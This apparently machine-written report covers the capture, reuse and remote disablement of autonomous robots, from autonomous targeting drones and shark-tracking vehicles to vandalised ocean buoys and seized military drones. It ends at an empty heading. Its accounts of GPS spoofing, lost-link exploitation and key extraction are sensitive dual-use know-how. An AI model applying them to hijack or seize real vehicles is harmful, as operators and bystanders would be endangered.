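# When autonomous robots are captured: seizure, reuse and remote disablement

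## Remote robots that decide for themselves, and what capture means

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its actions without a person approving each one. Planetary rovers, underwater survey vehicles, military drones and deep-space probes all do this to some degree, usually in places their owners cannot reach quickly. If someone else gets to the machine first, they may be able to learn from it or reuse it, though the owner may still be able to switch it off remotely.

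In this report, a unit is one robot, drone, vehicle or probe working away from its operator, and the operator is the person or body that sent the unit and is entitled to command it. Local autonomy is the unit's ability to choose its actions on the spot without the operator's approval. It ranges from a little, as in a drone that steadies itself in a gust, to a great deal, as in a drone that picks its own target.

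### Why operators give up the controls

The oldest reason for letting remote robots decide for themselves is distance. Radio signals travel at the speed of light and take about 1.3 seconds to get from the Earth to the Moon, according to The Brighter Side of News' *After 49 years in space Voyager 1 makes history*. A signal to Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. Voyager 1, the NASA probe launched in 1977, passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, as Gohd (2026) reported in *1 light-day from Earth!*, so a command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24.

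A probe coasting through empty space can tolerate the delay, though it makes faults harder to fix. Days before Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth, it stopped returning science and engineering data, although the carrier signal that normally carries the data remained strong, according to Head Topics' *Voyager 1 Becomes First Spacecraft to Reach One Light-Day from Earth*. Engineers must wait two days for the result of each test command. The delay is a much bigger problem for a machine moving over rough ground. A vehicle crossing the Moon at one metre per second travels about 2.6 metres between the moment its camera records a hole and the arrival of a correction from Earth. On Mars, when the planets are farthest apart, the same vehicle would travel about 2.6 kilometres.

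Water produces a similar delay over far shorter distances. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs ordinary radio signals within a few metres. Very low frequencies reach deeper but carry little data. Operators therefore signal to submerged vehicles with sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A sound signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach a vehicle two kilometres from its ship, roughly as long as a radio signal takes to travel from Earth to the Moon.

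Over a battlefield the distances are short, but the enemy deliberately jams the link between drone and operator. A jammer floods a receiver with noise so that it cannot pick out the operator's signal. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports tens of thousands of jammers along the front lines in Ukraine, and Fortune (2025) describes drones there that veer off course or fall out of the sky when Russian jammers interfere with their signals. Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation, so a drone may lose track of its position as well as contact with its pilot. One solution is optical navigation, in which a neural network works out the drone's position from camera images. The system that IEEE Spectrum describes lets a drone keep operating when every radio and satellite link is jammed.

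A remote pilot needs much less bandwidth to steer a drone than to see through its camera. *Survey on UAV Cellular Communications* (Fotouhi, Qiang and colleagues, 2018) reports that 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body, set requirements of 60 to 100 kilobits per second in each direction for command and control, and up to 50 megabits per second for what the drone sends back, such as live video. 3GPP marked only the command stream as critical. But a pilot who chooses targets by looking at the video needs both streams, while a drone that interprets its own images can do without either.

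Another reason to let a drone decide for itself is to limit its radio transmissions, which anyone with a direction finder can trace. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* points out that a command link may work against the "silent running" that a drone needs to slip into hostile airspace. This reason applies even when the link works perfectly. The same article notes that ordinary radio control, without satellites, is practical out to about 110 miles, and that a diving drone can drop too low to receive its operator's signal just before it strikes.

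Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that drones flying without a constant live link had become fairly common in Ukraine by August 2026. It also reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets with no human oversight, but Kyiv has not confirmed this.

### The ALMA flight at Karlskoga

A better-documented case is a January 2026 test at a range in Karlskoga, Sweden. The drone belonged to a BAE Systems Bofors programme called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition). A loitering munition stays in the air over an area while it searches for a target. Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala, supplied the targeting software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable,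 flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

People defined the mission and its parameters beforehand, and one of them pressed the button that started it. TechRadar's headline also mentions a human-drawn map, which the article does not describe. A pilot stood by and could have stepped in at any point. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, an Italian account, calls the engineering vehicle the highest-value target foreseen in the mission, which suggests that people had also set the targets' values in advance. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* fits this reading, since it describes onboard logic that selects targets using "mission requirements" and live data from the surroundings.

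The machine applied that scale, and no person approved its choice of target before the explosive fell. It had to identify the vehicles in the camera image and their types, locate them, pick the one that scored highest, and work out how to reach it.

TechRadar reports that the drone had a continuous connection throughout the exercise, while Tom's Hardware stresses that the mission needed no communication. Both can be true, but the flight was a weaker test than one under jamming, because the link was still available even though the drone did not use it. BAE's release does not mention the strike, so the only public accounts of it are Scaleout's demonstration video and press reports.

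In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force in June 2026, Scaleout cut the link to a laboratory computer rather than an aircraft. Tom's Hardware reports that the connection degraded and then went dead. The computer kept recognising objects and learning at full speed, logged its detections, and sent the backlog when the connection returned.

Weapons that choose among unseen targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters whose locations were unknown at launch. The Harpy can find a radar by its transmissions, but telling a parked engineering vehicle from a truck takes a trained vision model. Such models now run on boards that hobbyists can buy.

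### What such a machine has to carry

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) comes close to an inventory. It describes another flight at Karlskoga, on a different airframe and against other kinds of vehicle (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so its details do not transfer directly to the ALMA drone. But the two systems do the same job, and the post explains what each step requires.

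The drone begins with a trained vision model, which draws a box around each object in the camera image and labels it. To turn the box into a place on the ground, the software needs to know how large the real object is. The geometry is that of a pinhole camera:

distance = focal length × true size ÷ size in the image

If a camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels and a vehicle 7 metres long spans 70 pixels in its image, the vehicle is 100 metres away. The drone therefore has to store the dimensions of every type of target it can range this way. It then averages its estimates over many frames, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. Scaleout says the result came within one or two metres of the true position.

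A weighted formula ranks the targets. If the chosen target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the target's last stored position and looks again. These steps have to be quick because, at 20 metres per second, the drone travels 60 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds its vision model takes to process an image. Sending each image to a distant computer and waiting for the result would add to the error.

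So the drone holds a model of what enemy vehicles look like, a table of their sizes, a formula that encodes which of them its operator most wants to hit, and a running record of what it has found. In Scaleout's design, the drones share these records whenever a radio link is available, so one drone's memory can contain what the others saw. Without a link, each drone stores its detections until it can send them. A drone cut off from its operator therefore accumulates unsent information when the operator is least able to help it.

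A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, has a camera, a radio and enough software to stay level, but only its pilot, many kilometres away, knows what to look for.

This contrast is the central difficulty of the subject. A robot that needs no operator must carry everything it needs to act, so whoever holds the robot holds that too. This argument is reasoned from design, and evidence could weaken it in two ways. A captor who holds a memory chip may be unable to read it, and a robot may need to carry less than its builders put in. We need evidence from real seizures and laboratory work on recovered hardware to determine how much a captor gets in practice.

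### Four things an operator can lose

A captor is anyone who gains physical possession or effective command of a unit against the operator's wishes, and capture is the moment when that happens. A captor might carry off a crashed drone, or take one over by radio without touching it, for instance by spoofing, which means sending false signals, such as false satellite positions, that the unit accepts as real. Local autonomy alone does not prevent a takeover by radio. Scaleout lists GPS drift among its sources of error, so its drone apparently used satellite positions even though it needed no operator.

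When a drone is captured, its owner loses the airframe, motors and sensors, along with the money and time that went into them. The captor may fly the drone again, strip it for parts or put it on display, as Iran did with an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011. If the drone was cheap, losing the hardware can be the smallest part of the damage.

The loss of information is separate from the loss of the robot itself. A captor can copy maps, recorded images, target lists and launch positions, possibly without leaving a trace, so an operator may get a unit back in perfect order and never learn that somebody has read its memory. Information goes stale at very different speeds. A patrol route may be worthless by the next morning, while the coordinates of a base can stay useful for years.

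A unit also has an identity, which other drones and ground stations check before accepting its messages. It usually authenticates itself as part of the fleet with a secret stored on board. A captor who has that secret can send false reports under the unit's name or read messages meant for it, even from a laptop after the unit has been taken apart. The operator can stop this by removing the unit from the list of trusted members, but only if the operator knows about the capture and the other units receive the change.

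A captured unit's abilities are the hardest thing to take back, because the trained model and control software behind them run just as well on another machine of the same type. Using a captured unit, or a copy of it, for the captor's own purposes is called repurposing. The loss can be larger than one drone's experience. In Scaleout's federated learning scheme, each ground station trains on the data its own battalion has gathered and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which are combined into a common version for everyone. This protects the raw data, but it also means that the model aboard any one drone contains lessons from units its captor has never met.

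These losses can occur separately. If a drone erases its memory before landing in the wrong field, its operator loses the machine and perhaps little else. The operator keeps the machine but loses everything else when someone finds the drone, copies its storage card and puts the drone back.

### Finders, workshops and state laboratories

What a captor gets from a robot depends at least as much on skill as on motive. A curious finder, such as a hiker, a fisherman or a child, has no special tools or plan, but can carry the robot home, press its buttons, open a cover held by ordinary screws and pull out a memory card. A simple lock and an encrypted card stop nearly all of these finders. Animals sometimes find robots too, and can break or bury them.

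A workshop has soldering irons, chip readers, free software and people who repair electronics for a living. They can copy the contents of a memory chip, replace a damaged board, load new flight software if the maker hasn't blocked it, and fit the motors to another machine. The work takes days or weeks, and they usually give up on a part if breaking into it costs more than buying a replacement.

A state laboratory can go further. Its staff can dissolve a chip's packaging, examine the circuits under an electron microscope, and measure tiny changes in power use that reveal a key while the chip is computing with it. The laboratory may have several specimens, so it can risk destroying some. Most importantly, it can keep a chip it cannot read today until someone invents a method, perhaps a decade later. An alien civilisation that found an interstellar probe would be the extreme case of this kind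 of captor. Defences that only delay such a captor are still useful if the secrets lose their value over time.

A captured robot can also change hands. A drone that a farmer finds may be in a workshop two days later and in a laboratory the next month, and its designer has to guess which of these holders matters.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Most defences against a skilled captor use cryptography. Encryption turns readable data into what looks like noise, and a key is the long secret number needed to turn it back. If the encryption method is sound, knowing it doesn't help the captor, because the protection depends entirely on the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, so even a laboratory with no deadline looks for a stored copy of the key instead of trying to guess it.

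A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The operator computes the signature with a private key that it keeps to itself, and anybody who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one. If a unit carries only the operator's public key, it can recognise genuine orders, and a captor who reads out its whole memory still cannot forge orders to the rest of the fleet. To sign its own messages, however, the unit needs a private key of its own, which a captor can steal and use to impersonate it.

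A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An engineer can therefore compare hashes to find out whether the software on a recovered unit is still what left the factory, as long as the captor has not touched the computer doing the comparison.

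An operator with a live link to a drone could keep the encryption key for its map off the drone and send it when needed. A drone that has to open the map by itself after hours without contact must carry the key or the means to work it out, so the map's security depends on how hard it is to extract the key from the hardware.

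## When the animals or people being studied take the robot

Scientists and surveyors also lose robots to the animals they study and to people who live, fish or shop where the robots work. Eagles and fishermen whose nets catch on buoys have no use for a robot's encryption keys, but they can end a mission or disable a whole network. Operators have published counts of the damage.

### White sharks off Guadalupe Island

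In the autumn of 2013, a team of biologists and engineers used an underwater vehicle to follow white sharks near Guadalupe Island, off the Pacific coast of Mexico, to learn what the sharks do when they dive out of sight. Skomal, Hoyos-Padilla and colleagues (2015) describe the work in *Subsurface observations of white shark Carcharodon carcharias predatory behaviour*.

The vehicle was a REMUS-100, which can dive to 100 metres, and it carried six video cameras. The team fixed a transponder, a device that answers one sound signal with another, near the dorsal fin of each shark they wanted to follow. The vehicle sent out a ping every three seconds, and the transponder replied twice. The vehicle used the first reply to calculate the shark's distance and direction, and the second to get its depth. It then planned its own route to come up behind the shark, pass it, circle back and start again.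 People on the ship could adjust the vehicle's depth but did not steer it.

Over six missions totalling 13.6 hours, the cameras and sensors recorded 17 approaches, four bumps and nine bites, or about one bite every hour and a half. Ten sharks were involved, and the vehicle had not been following eight of them. The researchers had not expected any of this, and the navigation routine they describe just kept following the transponder. The first bite pushed the vehicle up 2.5 metres and sent its pitch, roll and turning rate readings to their maximum. On a later mission, a female held on for 15 seconds, and water leaked into the hull and ended the dive. Four days later, the team was using the vehicle to track sharks again.

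Skomal and colleagues think most of the biting was hunting. The sharks struck hard from behind and below, as they do with seals, whereas a shark warning off a rival tends to give a short, weaker bite towards the front of the body. National Geographic's *AUV shows what great white sharks do all day* attributes some of the approaches to curiosity. Different sharks may well have had different reasons, and one female bumped the vehicle only after it had closed in on her. None of the sharks carried the vehicle off. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), which built it, reports in *SharkCam Tracks Great Whites into the Deep* (2016) that the team returned in December 2015 with two vehicles.

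### Eagles over a gold mine

Drones are less sturdy. The mining company Gold Fields surveys its St Ives mine, near Kambalda in Western Australia, with the Trimble UX5, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and carbon fibre with a one-metre wingspan. It flies at about 125 metres and up to 92 kilometres an hour. The trade site UAS Vision reported that the mine had lost ten of these drones, one through human error and nine to wedge-tailed eagles, whose wingspan can exceed two metres. Each drone cost about AU$10,000 and its camera about the same, according to SiliconANGLE's *Watch Australian eagles attack and take down $10,000 drones* (2016).

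The surveyors' rule is to land the drone as soon as they see an eagle. But an eagle can drop from a great height before anyone notices it, and painting the drone to look like a bird did not help. Rick Steven, who flew the drones, considered fitting a device that Australian drivers use to frighten kangaroos off the road with high-pitched sound, but he doubted it would deter an eagle and thought it too cumbersome for the drone.

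Steven had more success changing the time of day he flew. In another report, UAS Vision says that he lost 12 drones to eagles in his first two and a half years, at a cost of about US$210,000. After he moved most of his flying to the morning, he lost two in a year and had two close calls. The change makes sense because eagles soar on warm rising air, which is weak early in the day. But the evidence is weak, because if attacks come at random at the earlier rate of 4.8 losses a year, about one year in seven will bring two or fewer anyway. The comparison also depends on how much he flew in each period.

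### Fishing boats and ocean buoys

Ocean buoys have a much longer record. A data buoy is an anchored float that measures the sea and the weather and reports by satellite. It makes no real decisions, but it has the same main weakness as a remote robot: its owners may not visit for a year. The Data Buoy Cooperation Panel, the international body that coordinates buoy networks, set out the losses in *Ocean Data Buoy Vandalism* (2011).

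Fish gather around floating objects, so tuna crews look for buoys, tie their boats to them and set nets around them. Some drag a buoy out of position and let it go, then catch the fish that follow it back. When a line or net snags on the mooring, the easiest way to free it is to cut the mooring. Crews also remove solar cells, sensors and sometimes the entire buoy, and a few people have shot at buoys.

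Between 2000 and 2007, about one in eight mooring deployments in the TAO array, a set of Pacific buoys used to forecast El Niño, replaced equipment that people had damaged or taken. The crew of a maintenance cruise in May and June 2009 found signs of interference on nine of the 21 buoys they visited. The problem was worse in the Indian Ocean, where governments had installed tsunami detectors after the 2004 disaster. Each detector has a pressure recorder on the sea floor that signals by sound to a surface buoy, which relays the warning to a satellite. The Data Buoy Cooperation Panel counted 31 incidents from late 2006 to October 2010, and in about half of them the owners lost the surface buoy or all its electronics. One station in the Bay of Bengal had four incidents in a row.

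The panel estimates that a typical incident costs about $100,000 in equipment, $100,000 in ships and labour, and $100,000 in lost data. In September 2010, nine of the Indian Ocean detectors were out of action because of vandalism and eleven were working. The following month a tsunami killed hundreds of people in Indonesia's Mentawai Islands, and newspapers wrongly blamed a vandalised buoy for the failure of the warning.

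### hitchBOT and the robot in the mall

The Canadian researchers David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller built hitchBOT, a robot that could not walk and relied on strangers to give it rides. It had a plastic bucket for a body and foam pool noodles for arms and legs, and it could hold a simple conversation, take photographs and report its position. In 2014 drivers carried it across Canada from Halifax to Victoria, and in 2015 it toured Germany and the Netherlands. That July it set out from Massachusetts for San Francisco. About two weeks later, on 1 August, somebody wrecked it in Philadelphia, and its head was never found.

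One destruction is not enough to estimate how often people destroy robots like hitchBOT, and the motive is unknown because no culprit was identified. On every trip, everyone who gave hitchBOT a lift had complete physical control of it, and nearly all of them passed it on.

In a Japanese shopping mall, researchers watched children repeatedly block a robot's path, insult it, and sometimes kick or punch it. They built a statistical model of when abuse was likely, based on how long children had been with the robot, how crowded the corridor was and whether adults were nearby. The robot distinguished children from adults by height. The team combined the model with a simulation of pedestrian movement so that the robot could estimate the risk in advance. When the risk rose, it headed for a busier area or towards an adult. In a trial in the mall, children abused the robot less when it used the model.

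Researchers at the same mall asked children why they had abused the robot. Over 13 days, they obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it. If children abuse a robot to see it react, one that cries out or pleads may invite more abuse, and leaving early is probably the better response.

### Captors who mean no harm

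Unlike hostile captors, most of the people and animals in these cases did not want what the machine contained, and some were trying to help. Buoy operators use "vandalism" for any human interference, including accidents, but the Data Buoy Cooperation Panel notes that some operators dislike the term because it insults crews who did damage without knowing it. A crew that finds a buoy adrift may regard taking it aboard as salvage. hitchBOT needed people to carry it away. A motion sensor would register much the same thing during a rescue as during a theft, so any automatic response to being moved is risky.

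Secrecy also matters less here, because the buoy networks share their measurements openly through the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system. A thief gains almost no information by opening the case. The panel says that there is no market for a complete buoy and that the parts would rarely be worth the cost of a special voyage. Even so, some raiders had brought the tools to undo "vandal-resistant" fasteners.

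For a machine like this, a tamper response (an automatic reaction to physical interference) can do more harm than good. If the engineers at Guadalupe Island had set their vehicle to erase its memory after a violent jolt, the first bite would have wiped the footage that became the expedition's main result.

Defences can also injure animals and people. Australian drone operators considered fitting pepper spray to deter eagles but dropped the idea because it might hurt the birds. The species is legally protected, at least in South Australia, according to Landscape South Australia's *Living with eagles*. For robots at sea, the panel suggested that designers look into "active intrusion deterrents" along with alarms and beacons. An alarm is harmless enough, but a device that shocks or burns would hurt a deckhand who had come to free a net, or a child who found the buoy on a beach. Explosives that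 destroy a memory chip are more dangerous, and the law restricts booby-traps.

Even a machine with no defences can be dangerous to handle. Lithium batteries may catch fire if someone punctures them or seawater gets in, propellers can start without warning, and a mooring line under tension can whip back if it breaks. Designers can reduce these risks with a clearly marked off switch, a battery compartment that stays sealed when the rest of the case is opened, and a propeller that stops when the vehicle leaves the water. These measures also help thieves, but that matters little for a buoy that publishes its data.

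### What happens to the data

The interference also affects the measurements. One tracked shark at Guadalupe Island spent most of her mission more than 150 metres down and came up four times. Video showed that on three of those ascents she was swimming up to the robot. With only a depth recorder, a biologist might have taken all four for part of her normal routine.

Skomal and colleagues also suggest that the sharks may feed between 0.1 and 1.2 kilometres from the shore, because nearly all the encounters happened there. But encounters could only happen where the vehicle went, and its course depended on which sharks the team had tagged. The depths of the attacks are hard to interpret for the same reason, as Skomal and colleagues acknowledge, because the vehicle spent most of its time at those depths. A small boat separately followed the tagged sharks for up to six hours, much longer than any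 of the vehicle's missions. Those extra hours of tracking could show how the sharks behave when the robot is absent.

Fishing crews damage TAO buoys most often at the eastern and western ends of the array, near land and the big tuna grounds, so the missing data are concentrated there. A statistician who treated the gaps as random would be too confident about those areas. The US agency that runs the array estimated that vandalism reduced the quality of its data by 15 to 20 per cent. In 2009 buoys dropped out while an El Niño was developing, which made it harder for scientists to describe the event and predict its course. A damaged buoy can also keep transmitting misleading data. A cruise in 2009 found one eight nautical miles from its proper position.

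If the mall robot avoids groups of children without adults, it will record fewer of them, so a study of how children treat robots would underestimate the abuse.

### Which defences have worked

Building equipment to resist damage has the best record, though nobody has tested it in a controlled comparison. The Guadalupe Island vehicle was bitten nine times and leaked once. Buoy engineers have replaced aluminium with stainless steel, fitted fasteners that need special tools, and designed smooth hulls with nowhere to tie a boat. Canada put longer, heavier chain at the top of its moorings and had lost none by the time the panel reported in 2011, though it had lost only a few before the change. The panel considered hardening and avoidance the most effective measures so far. Even so, someone cut one of the new cone-shaped buoys from its mooring off Indonesia. Armour also makes a buoy harder to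 service at sea, and shielding around the sensors can disturb a long climate record.

Hiding a machine works when it can do its job out of sight. Operators of the TAO array moved some moorings below the surface, where crews can't see them or tie up to them. These buoys can't measure the wind or report by satellite while underwater. India instead redesigned its tsunami buoys without solar cells, which left less on deck worth stealing.

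Withdrawing a robot protects it but limits the work it can do. Steven flew only in the mornings and lost the afternoons, and buoy operators abandoned some sites in all three tropical oceans after repeated damage. Other sites are too useful to leave, so the United States kept three coastal weather stations going through 24 mooring failures that it blamed on vandalism.

Labels help only if the finder is willing to act on them. The US National Weather Service has long attached return instructions to its balloon-borne instruments and has got back roughly one in five. Finders have little use for a lost weather instrument, but a buoy is a good place to fish. Some buoys carry warnings in several languages, and operators have also handed out leaflets, posters and even shirts with pictures of buoys on them. IOC and WMO's *Outreach Strategy to Reduce Damage to Ocean Data Buoys From Vandalism* (2017)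 reports that these efforts have had limited success. Tracking beacons also depend on people acting on them, and authorities have sometimes been unable or unwilling to recover a stolen buoy even when its GPS showed where it was.

Local consent is the hardest of these measures to judge. India broadcast television appeals in several coastal states, but many of the boats near its buoys may come from other countries. In December 2009 the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific banned its members' vessels from fishing within one nautical mile of a data buoy, and other tuna commissions adopted similar measures. The IOC and WMO still count 66 confirmed incidents on TAO buoys between January 2013 and May 2016, and some new buoys disappeared within hours. There might have been more incidents without the bans. But governments agreed to the bans on behalf of crews that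 inspectors often couldn't reach, and a crew that obeys gives up a good fishing spot. An agreement with the crews would probably have to offer them something in return.

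## How adversaries seize, copy and reuse a unit

A hostile military may want the machine itself, unlike most of the people who damaged ocean buoys, who wanted fish. It can begin capturing a machine in flight by attacking the radio signals the machine depends on. The best-known case is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 Sentinel drone in December 2011, though people still disagree about how Iran got it.

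### The Sentinel at Kashmar

Lockheed Martin built the RQ-170, a tailless stealth jet, and the US Air Force flew it on spying missions for the CIA from Kandahar in Afghanistan. On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured one near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. State television later showed the aircraft almost whole, with a dent in the left wing and banners hiding its underside.

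The fullest account of a takeover comes from an anonymous Iranian engineer, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link to its operators, which left it on autopilot, and then sent it false satellite positions. The drone landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said it scraped its underside on landing because the two places differed in height by a few metres. The specialists did not need to break the codes on the command link, because they never sent the drone a command.

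American officials blamed a malfunction. NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* repeats one official's 2011 estimate of "a 95 percent chance that it just malfunctioned". The official began with "if this happened", so the figure was probably a guess based on how drones are usually lost. The malfunction account also didn't explain how a drone could fall from high altitude and stay nearly whole. Some officials responded that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display.

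The engineer's story has more technical problems. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) points out that a landing requires the right runway heading and an approach clear of obstacles, as well as the right altitude. Its follow-up two days later, *Infographic* (2011), adds that an RQ-170 that loses its link circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out, rather than flying home to land. A crew near the runway normally lands it, because the delay over a satellite link is too long for landing. The RQ-170's procedures are secret, so outsiders can't check this, but if it is right, the drone had no automatic landing for Iran to redirect.

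Navigation is another difficulty. A CIA drone should have used encrypted military GPS signals, which Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call "incredibly difficult to spoof", although they mention a conjecture that the drone might have fallen back on civilian signals. Military aircraft also usually carry an inertial navigation system, which calculates position by adding up the aircraft's measured accelerations and turns. Nobody can falsify those measurements by radio. A good system drifts by only a kilometre or two an hour, and Kashmar is some 800 kilometres from Kandahar, so a drone that compared its two position estimates should have detected the disagreement. But many aircraft use satellite positions to correct the drift, which can introduce a false position into the inertial system.

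David Cenciotti, who wrote both Aviationist articles, proposed an explanation that would have required less of the Iranians. He thinks they jammed the drone's satellite link and it began to circle. They may also have fed it false positions that drew it off course. It then came down when it ran out of fuel, perhaps under a parachute, which he admits is speculation. His account fits the light damage, but the drone could have circled and come down the same way if the link had failed on its own. The public evidence doesn't settle which happened.

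In February 2019 a Revolutionary Guards commander made a larger claim with weaker evidence, saying that Iran had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq. An Iranian news agency published video as proof. In *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?*, Bellingcat matched the scenes to places around Haditha in Iraq and judged the footage genuine. It shows a drone making a forced landing and, later, an air strike destroying a wreck, almost certainly to keep it out of enemy hands. The video does not show Iran flying the aircraft, and a captor who could fly it might have sent it towards Iran. Intercepting a drone's video is much easier than controlling the drone. By 2009 militants in Iraq had recorded unencrypted video from American Predators with cheap, off-the-shelf software.

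### From a lost link to the wrong runway

The engineer's account of what happened at Kashmar, whether or not it is true, depends on the lost-link procedure, a set of steps that most remotely operated drones follow when they lose contact with their operator. Engineers choose these steps before the flight, often with accidents in mind, but an enemy can trigger them deliberately by jamming the link.

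If the drone circles and waits, a captor underneath only has to keep jamming until the fuel runs out. If it lands at once, it may come down close to whoever cut the link. Flying home is usually best for its owner because it takes the drone out of reach, but the drone can only get there if it can determine its position. A drone like the one at Karlskoga, which can finish its mission alone, is the least vulnerable to jamming, but it also carries the most for a captor to find if it crashes.

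False positions can bring a homing drone down in the wrong place even though its autopilot works perfectly. Suppose that the autopilot flies until its estimated position matches the stored coordinates of its base, and call the error in the estimate *e* (estimated position minus true position). The drone then stops when

true position + *e* = base

so it comes down at base − *e*. If false signals place it 50 kilometres east of where it really is, it lands 50 kilometres west of home, and its log records a normal flight.

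In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tried to take over a drone in flight using false GPS signals. They set the university's Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone of a kind that police forces use, to hover about 60 feet above the ground at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. From a hilltop some 620 metres away, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys transmitted false civilian signals, which the drone's receiver accepted. The autopilot then moved the drone to correct an error that did not exist. In the last three demonstrations, the team forced it sharply downwards while a safety pilot stood by. This worked because the drone used GPS for its vertical speed, although it took its height from an altimeter, not GPS.

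The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls the team's work the first unequivocal demonstration that a spoofer can commandeer a drone. However, the control was brief. To steer the drone, the team had to know its true position to within metres at every moment, and Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone this way is easy but steering it precisely is hard. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) reports that the White Sands tests used an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) proposes a strategy for controlling a moving drone, based on a simplified model of how it flies.

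The test used a hovering civilian helicopter, which is very different from a stealth jet with encrypted receivers. It makes the Iranian engineer's account more plausible in principle, but it doesn't resolve the objections about landing, encryption and inertial navigation.

Shepard and colleagues knew of no quick or cheap fix. They wanted regulators to require heavier civilian drones to resist or detect false signals, and satellites to sign their civilian broadcasts so receivers could check them. Europe's Galileo satellites now do this. Optical navigation avoids the problem, but the drone may have to carry stored maps or pictures of the ground, which a captor can look for.

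### Lifted out of the water

An adversary can capture a slow machine at sea without using false signals. An ocean glider, for example, is an underwater vehicle that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its small wings turn that movement into forward travel. It moves more slowly than a person walks, and at the end of a survey it floats at the surface until its ship arrives.

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was trying to recover two gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship launched a small boat, and its crew took one of the gliders. According to the Pentagon's account in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016), the whole incident took place within 500 yards, and the Chinese ship ignored radio demands for the glider and sailed away, announcing that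 it was returning to normal operations. An American official quoted in Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016) said the glider was clearly marked in English.

China returned the glider on 19 December, close to where its sailors had picked it up, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). The Pentagon described the glider as an unclassified instrument for measuring salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. These properties matter to a navy because they affect how far sonar carries. China had the glider for four days, which was long enough to open the case and copy whatever could be read.

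Iran seized three American Saildrone Explorers in 2022. These are uncrewed sailing boats about seven metres long, which the US Navy was using to watch shipping with cameras and radar. In late August a Revolutionary Guards ship took one in tow in the Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived, and the Iranians released the boat after about four hours. A few days later an Iranian warship took two more from the Red Sea and returned them the next day, with American destroyers nearby. US officials said that the cameras were missing. After the August seizure, the Navy had said that the boats stored no sensitive or classified information.

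### Ownership and return

The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service is immune on the high seas from the jurisdiction of every other state. China has joined the convention. The United States has not, but it accepts most of these rules as customary law. A glider may not count as a ship, though, because the convention doesn't define "ship" and its definition of a warship requires a crew.

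The American claim to the glider doesn't depend on that question, though. Finding someone else's property at sea does not make the finder its owner, and even a genuine salvor normally earns a reward rather than the property. The *Bowditch* was nearby and trying to collect the glider, so nobody could reasonably have thought it was abandoned.

Neither China nor Iran openly claimed to own what it had taken at sea. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships, and Iran called the Saildrones a danger to navigation. Naval Today's *China returns seized US Navy underwater glider* reports that China also justified the seizure by saying the glider was spying on Chinese operations. According to The Washington Times (2016), by 17 December China and the United States had agreed on the glider's return, though the United States still objected to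 the seizure.

The United States had a much weaker claim to the RQ-170. Foreign military aircraft need a state's permission to enter its airspace, and the RQ-170 entered Iran without it. Iran complained to the UN Security Council about the flight and refused President Obama's request for the aircraft. A Revolutionary Guards commander, quoted in The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?*, called it a war trophy. A state may keep enemy military equipment it captures in an armed conflict, but the two countries were not openly at war in 2011, so the term applied only loosely. The United States still had little legal leverage to recover the aircraft.

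The machines that were returned had all been in international waters, which suggests that the law had some effect. But they were also unclassified, and American warships were nearby in the Saildrone cases, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

### Copying a captured design

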